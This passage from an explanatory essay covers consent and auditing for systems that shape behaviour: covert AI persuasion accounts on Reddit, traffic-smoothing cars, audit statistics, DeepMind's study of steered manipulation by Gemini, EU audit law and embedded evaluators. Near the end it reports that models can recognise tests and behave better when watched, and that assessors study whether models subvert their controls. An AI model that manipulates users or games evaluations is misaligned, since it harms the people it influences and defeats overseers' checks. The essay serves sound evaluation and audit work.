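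The claim that disclosure was impossible is only partly true. Naming the accounts would have spoiled the experiment, but the researchers could have asked for volunteers willing to encounter some unidentified AI accounts over the following months. The philosopher Sissela Bok similarly suggested that a community can debate a deceptive practice, such as the use of unmarked police cars, in advance without learning where each car is. The moderators said they often help researchers who approach them first. They also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without unwitting participants.

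Nobody asked the moderators, apparently in part because they might well have refused. Even their permission might not have been enough. Moderators can enforce a forum's rules, but members don't usually elect them, and few members would expect a moderator to agree to psychological experiments on their behalf.

### Drivers who cannot be asked

A controlled vehicle can't get permission from the driver behind it. By using a public road, that driver has accepted that other cars will sometimes be slow, but hasn't necessarily accepted a fleet whose purpose is to manage their speed. Coordination can make a difference even when each vehicle does nothing unusual. For example, three lorries driving side by side at 30 mph may each be within the law, but together they form a roadblock.

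A road authority might be able to license traffic-smoothing cars on behalf of the drivers behind them. Road authorities already set speed limits without each driver's consent, and most people accept this because the authority answers to an elected government, publishes its rules and can change them after complaints. To license the cars, the authority would have to do more than cooperate with the engineers, which is what Tennessee's transportation department did for the CIRCLES test. It would have to state publicly what the cars are for, how much delay they may cause and when the permission ends, and give the drivers behind them somewhere to complain.

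A shared benefit makes such a decision easier to defend. In simulated stop-and-go traffic, the CIRCLES cars cut fuel use by about a fifth and average speed by about 2%, which adds about 37 seconds to a 30-minute drive. But a change that benefits people on average can still fail to benefit some of them. A driver in an electric car saves less from smoother driving than one in an old diesel, and a carer paid by the visit loses more from a delay.

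Small, reversible effects also need less justification than large or lasting ones. The driver behind can change lanes, and the car no longer affects them once the trip ends. But small delays add up: thirty-seven seconds lost twice a day for 230 working days comes to nearly five hours a year. An authority should therefore limit the yearly total as well as the delay on each trip.

The objection to all of this is that it replaces consent instead of obtaining it. A neighbour who repaints your fence while you are away doesn't have your permission, even if he does a good job, it costs you nothing and the street committee voted for it. The objection is correct, but it can't be decisive on a road, because every car affects the ones behind it, as when an impatient driver starts a traffic wave. If every driver had to agree to a change, any one of them could block an improvement for everyone else, and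 the existing jams, which nobody agreed to either, would continue.

A public benefit can stand in for consent only where asking is impossible. A campaign's bot can ask a voter in its first message whether she wants to talk to an AI that is trying to win her vote, and the Zurich researchers could have asked for volunteers, so a public benefit doesn't excuse either from asking. The cases also differ in whether they depend on secrecy. The researchers' Reddit accounts worked partly because people believed they were real users, while a traffic-smoothing car would still work if every driver knew about it.

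European law currently offers little help to a driver stuck behind someone else's car. The Digital Services Act protects users of online platforms and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would protect consumers, but the driver is neither in this situation.

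## How to audit a system that shapes behaviour

A petition chatbot that raises signing by 20 percentage points has done what its operator wanted. That figure doesn't show whether people signed because of what they learned or because they felt guilty, whether a few of them came to harm, or whether they still agreed with the petition a month later. An audit that covers these questions has six steps:

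1. State the intended change and the permitted means, such as "more signatures, with no false claims and no appeals to guilt".
2. Fix a baseline: what would happen without the system, or with a plainer one.
3. Measure the effect against that baseline.
4. Inspect the tactics by comparing what the system did with the permitted means.
5. Look for harm in small groups that an average could hide.
6. Follow up later, once the novelty has worn off.

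The operator should write down the goal, the means and the baseline before seeing any results. Someone who checks ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result even if the system has no effect.

The choice of baseline matters because companies often compare a new version only with the one before it, which can hide a gradual change. Suppose each of ten updates raises the share of users who make a harmful choice by 0.3 percentage points, starting from 10%. A trial with 10,000 people per version would have only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting each rise, but the total rise would be three points. An operator can detect the total rise by keeping a random group of users on the original version or off the system.

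### When people affect one another

An ordinary randomised trial assumes that giving the system to one person doesn't change what happens to anyone else. HeartSteps could randomise every prompt separately because a prompt on one person's phone hardly affects how much other people walk. The assumption fails on roads and social networks, a problem statisticians call interference.

A researcher can't assign one driver behind a controlled vehicle to the treatment group and the next driver to the control group, because both have to follow the same car. Comparing the smoothed lane with the one beside it doesn't work either, because drivers can change lanes. If impatient drivers who use 3 litres of fuel move to the neighbouring lane, the smoothed lane burns 3 litres less and its neighbour 3 litres more. The comparison then shows a difference of 6 litres, although the road as a whole has saved nothing.

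On a social network, a trial can hide part of an effect because users in one group influence users in the other, which is called interference. Suppose a new ranking leads each user to write 4 more hostile posts per thousand, and seeing friends' hostile posts provokes up to 6 more, in proportion to the share of friends who have the new ranking. If everyone switched, users would write 10 more hostile posts per thousand. A trial that gave the new ranking to a random half of users would find a difference of only 4, because about half of everyone's friends would have it and their posts would provoke both groups equally.

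Researchers can recover most of the missing effect by randomising whole areas (a cluster design). In the table, 80% of a user's friends are assumed to live in the same city.

| What the researchers randomise | Rise with the new ranking | Rise with the old ranking | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Whole cities | 9.4 | 0.6 | 8.8 |

Comparing whole cities rather than individual users makes the results less precise, because people in the same city resemble one another. In a study of 40 cities with 5,000 users each, if differences between cities account for 1% of the variation in hostility, the 200,000 users provide about as much information as 3,900 unrelated people would.

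Randomising by time period suits a system that reaches everyone in one place at once. The CIRCLES test lasted one working week, and Lee and colleagues could compare only two of its mornings, with controllers running on both. In a stronger design, researchers would toss a coin each morning to decide whether to run the controllers, and would measure fuel use across all lanes. If fuel use normally varied from morning to morning with a standard deviation of 8%, they would need about 40 mornings with the controllers and 40 without, or 16 working weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% saving.

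This design also requires the effect to disappear between periods. A jam clears overnight, but a driver who learned on Monday to cut into the gaps still knows how to do it on Tuesday, when the controllers are off. Feeds are harder to test this way because the accounts that people follow under one ranking stay in their feeds under the next. Researchers can leave a break between periods, but randomising areas is better for effects that last months.

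### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

The study by Akbulut and colleagues, published in March 2026, is the fullest public attempt to measure both an assistant's tactics and its effect on people. It consists of nine experiments, one for each of three domains (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. The 10,101 participants were in the United States (3,749), the United Kingdom (3,590) and India (2,762).

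Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A random third then read information cards, and the rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy. Under "explicit steering", they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they specified no tactics and told it not to invent facts or deceive. The cards favoured one side too, so the study measures the conversation's effect beyond that of one-sided reading.

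Participants then rated their view again and faced two choices with apparent consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, and could ask to see an adviser and stake real bonus money on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask for advice and spend their bonus on a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

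The percentages below come from the study's published counts. A view "flipped" if it began on the side opposite the model's goal and crossed the midpoint. It "strengthened" if it began neutral or on the model's side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
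| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
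| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where non-explicit steering strengthened views significantly less often than the cards did. A developer that tested its assistant only on health questions could therefore conclude that it was barely persuasive. Participants in India also responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

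The researchers used a language model to search every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Replies with these cues were thus more than three times as common under explicit steering, but the model being tested was about equally effective in the policy experiments under both kinds of steering. Across all three domains, the two kinds of steering differed significantly on only three of the 12 outcomes.

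Participants were less likely to move towards the model's view if it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't show that guilt fails as a tactic, because the model may have used it when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for testing many correlations at once.

An auditor therefore can't infer how much a system will influence people by counting cues, and a small effect doesn't prove that the method was free of manipulation. But the study gives only limited evidence about manipulation itself. Its efficacy figures count everyone the model influenced, including people who responded to good arguments, so the 65% of participants who changed funds under explicit steering is not a rate of successful manipulation. The health cards looked like reviews from focus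 groups and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the model's weak results in the health experiments. Akbulut and colleagues measured cues only in the policy experiments, because they had checked their automated judge only on that subject.

The study also kept the stakes low for ethical reasons, and it left out companionship and mental health, where users may depend more on the assistant. A company ran the study on its own model, although Akbulut and colleagues published their protocols so that others can repeat it.

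### Benchmarks and simulated users

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) looks for manipulative design patterns in a chatbot's replies, such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. A developer can run a test like this on every new version in an afternoon, and would notice if an update made the chatbot start pressing users to stay when they try to leave. But each test is a single exchange, so it misses tactics that build up over a conversation. Because no real user is involved, it also measures only the chatbot's propensity to manipulate, not the effect on people.

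Simulated users let developers run longer tests and try tactics that would be unethical to try on people. Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations in which language models played users with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to advice. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real participants. The researchers attributed the higher rates mainly to differences between how real and simulated users talk, though they were also able to instruct the model more aggressively when no real person was involved.

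A simulated user is a response model, so it has the same weakness as the simulated drivers that never learned to cut in. It can show what an assistant might try on a lonely or gullible person. How reliably it shows whether the attempt would work depends on how well the language model playing the user imitates such a person.

### Harm that an average hides

Suppose 2% of an assistant's users are vulnerable to one of its tactics, which raises the share of them who make a harmful choice from 10% to 30%. The other 98% choose harmfully 10% of the time whether or not the assistant uses the tactic. An auditor runs a trial with 10,000 people in each arm:

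| Group tested | People per arm | Without the tactic | With the tactic | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10% | 10.4% | 0.4 points | 0.43 points |
| Vulnerable people only | 200 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.9 points |

The standard error measures how much a difference typically varies by chance, and a result usually needs to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. In the full trial, the effect is smaller than its standard error, so the auditor would probably report no harm. Among the 200 vulnerable people in each arm, the effect is five times its standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, the auditor would need nearly 90,000 people per arm if they tested the overall average, but only about 60 per arm if they tested vulnerable people alone.

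If the tactic also made the other 98% less likely to make a harmful choice, by 0.41 percentage points, the overall difference would be zero and the average would look reassuring.

The auditor has to identify the vulnerable people first, but can make some mistakes. If a questionnaire flags 500 people in each arm, including 160 of the 200 who are vulnerable, the effect among flagged people is 6.4 points, still three times its standard error. People have to answer the questionnaire before they talk to the assistant, because an assistant that makes people lonelier would otherwise change who counts as lonely.

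Searching through many groups creates false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% threshold will, on average, find one "harmed" group even if the system is harmless. To guard against this, the auditor can name the groups in advance, based on how the system might hurt them, or search for a harmed group in half the data and check the result in the other half. In the example, each half would contain about 100 vulnerable people per arm, which is enough to confirm a 20-point effect.

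Recruiting vulnerable people to see whether an assistant harms them is hard to justify. A safer test would replace the harmful choice with a trivial one, such as picking the worse of two free gifts, though people may guard themselves less when little is at stake. An auditor can also examine the assistant's behaviour instead of the users'. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful advice to 2% of users and suitable advice to the rest. An auditor could have found this without exposing anyone, by sending the same question with different descriptions of the person asking.

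### Checking again later

Some harms don't show up on the day of the trial. Gausen reports that people came to want more of an assistant's company while enjoying it less, a pattern that only repeated measurement could reveal. If auditors had measured enjoyment just once, after the first conversation, they would have approved the product. If they had counted return visits, the product would have looked better every week.

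Auditors therefore have to ask about wanting and enjoying separately in the follow-up, and include people who have stopped using the system. Suppose 1,000 people start using a coaching app and 300 are unhappy with it. If 200 of those 300 leave before the follow-up and nobody else does, a survey of the remaining users will find that 12.5% are unhappy instead of 30%. Auditors can avoid most of this error by continuing to pay people to answer even after they stop using the app.

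### What outsiders can check

Anyone with cameras beside a motorway can measure how a traffic-smoothing car affects the traffic behind it. But feeds and assistants show each person something different in private, so outsiders need other ways to measure their effects.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | What the system shows or says to a scripted user | How real people respond |
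| Data donation | What volunteers saw and did | The experience of people who don't volunteer |
| Browser-extension experiments | How people respond to a changed order of items | Effects in phone apps |
| Published risk reports and audits | The risks and safeguards a company reports | Most of the underlying data |
| Researcher access to platform data | Patterns across many users | Anything the platform leaves out of the dataset |
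| Embedded assessors | Internal models, tests and training records | How users' lives changed |

De Freitas and colleagues in effect used test accounts when they had GPT-4o say goodbye to companion apps. To test whether a system targets lonely users, a researcher could open 200 accounts, use the same script in all of them except for a mention of loneliness in half, and compare the replies. Because new accounts have no history, this test may miss a system that adapts to a person over months.

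Data donation gives auditors real users' histories with a system. European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can pass on to researchers. But volunteers are rarely typical users, and someone who is ashamed of how much time they spend with a chatbot is unlikely to donate the transcripts.

Other tools have disappeared. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that X ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Meta has since agreed, subject to a court's approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. Boutopoulou, who works for a British taskforce on data access, asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work.

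### Measuring the power to steer

An outsider may not know what a platform is trying to do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring how far it could move people, whatever its goal. They define performative power as

P = the maximum, over every action f the firm could take, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do after action f, dist measures the distance between the two, and E is the expected value. For a video platform, z might be the minutes a viewer spends on political videos each week. If one possible change to the ranking would shift viewers by an average of 6 minutes and another by 10, the platform's performative power is at least 10 minutes.

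Because P is a maximum, the effect of any single action is a lower bound on it, so researchers don't have to find the most powerful action. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the effect of display position. A platform could move an item from second place to first for everyone, so existing studies of how that move changes the number of people who choose the item already provide a lower bound.

The measure also helps predict how a firm will behave. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power gains almost nothing by steering people, so it may as well learn to predict them. In their model, a monopoly that personalises its decisions has the most power, and competition between two perfectly interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero. *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the idea to roads, measuring how far a navigation service could redirect traffic by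 changing its published forecasts.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt later made the measurement with real search users, without needing the search companies' cooperation. Volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random, and the researchers used tens of thousands of clicks to estimate how much a search engine could change what people click on by reordering the results.

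Performative power measures how much a firm could change people's behaviour, so a high value isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The change is measured as a distance, which is never negative, so helping people eat better counts the same as making them eat worse. A regulator could still use the measure to decide which firms to audit first.

### Audit duties in European law

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic" risks of their services, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the resulting documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. The authors' outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library of these documents, with an AI assistant that people can ask about them.

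Article 40 gives researchers access to platforms' data so that they can study these risks. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, who said the rules now cover some 25 services. ChatGPT was added recently and is classed as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI assistants. This puts a major assistant under the same duties as a feed, though its owner could dispute whether those duties cover conversations that involve no searching.

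The Act doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by offering only aggregated, anonymised, numerical datasets that they have specified in advance. An audit limited to these datasets could miss a large effect on vulnerable users. In the example above, a table of averages would show the 0.4-point difference but not the 20-point difference, unless the platform happened to report vulnerable users separately.

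Some duties are easier to check from outside. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, says in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms should present feeds with and without profiling equally and shouldn't nudge users towards the profiled one. A handful of test accounts could show whether a platform does this, but not whether it also obeys the Board's instruction to stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiled feed is active.

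The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of AI models comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the code defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. It also focuses mostly on influence over large populations or important decision-makers. A companion app that harms a few hundred isolated users might pass the code's tests but fail any audit that looked at those users separately.

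### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, two AI developers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

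*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. They can use several models, read the models' raw reasoning, and examine many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays Transluce no fee.

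The terms also restrict what the public will learn. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

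In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but complains that the arrangement falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. Talking to staff matters a great deal in an audit of influence, because an engineer could explain why the company kept a particular farewell message, which transcripts may not show.

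Deeper access doesn't guarantee a fuller public account. METR used its position at Anthropic to study how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, though they at least know the evidence exists.

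Most of these assessors also don't study users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people spent four months studying whether models try to subvert their own controls. Even Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's tests for manipulation, won't run an experiment on ChatGPT users. An embedded team could find that a model learned to flatter and still not know whether the flattery changed anyone's decisions.

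### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an official emissions test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often, so safety tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason outsiders should see a model throughout its development instead of just before release.

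A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and a benchmark's stock prompts probably look more like a test than a conversation with a real person does. A low score on a manipulation benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model behaves well with its users. Auditors can check by comparing how often manipulative cues appear in tests and in a sample of real conversations, provided the operator lets them see both and the users' privacy is protected.

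The most realistic audit would randomly assign people to different versions of the assistant during ordinary use. The model would then have no separate test to detect. But users wouldn't know they were being studied, and people objected to Facebook's experiment on emotions for this reason. An operator could meet that objection by recruiting volunteers who agree in advance, as the Zurich researchers could have done on Reddit.
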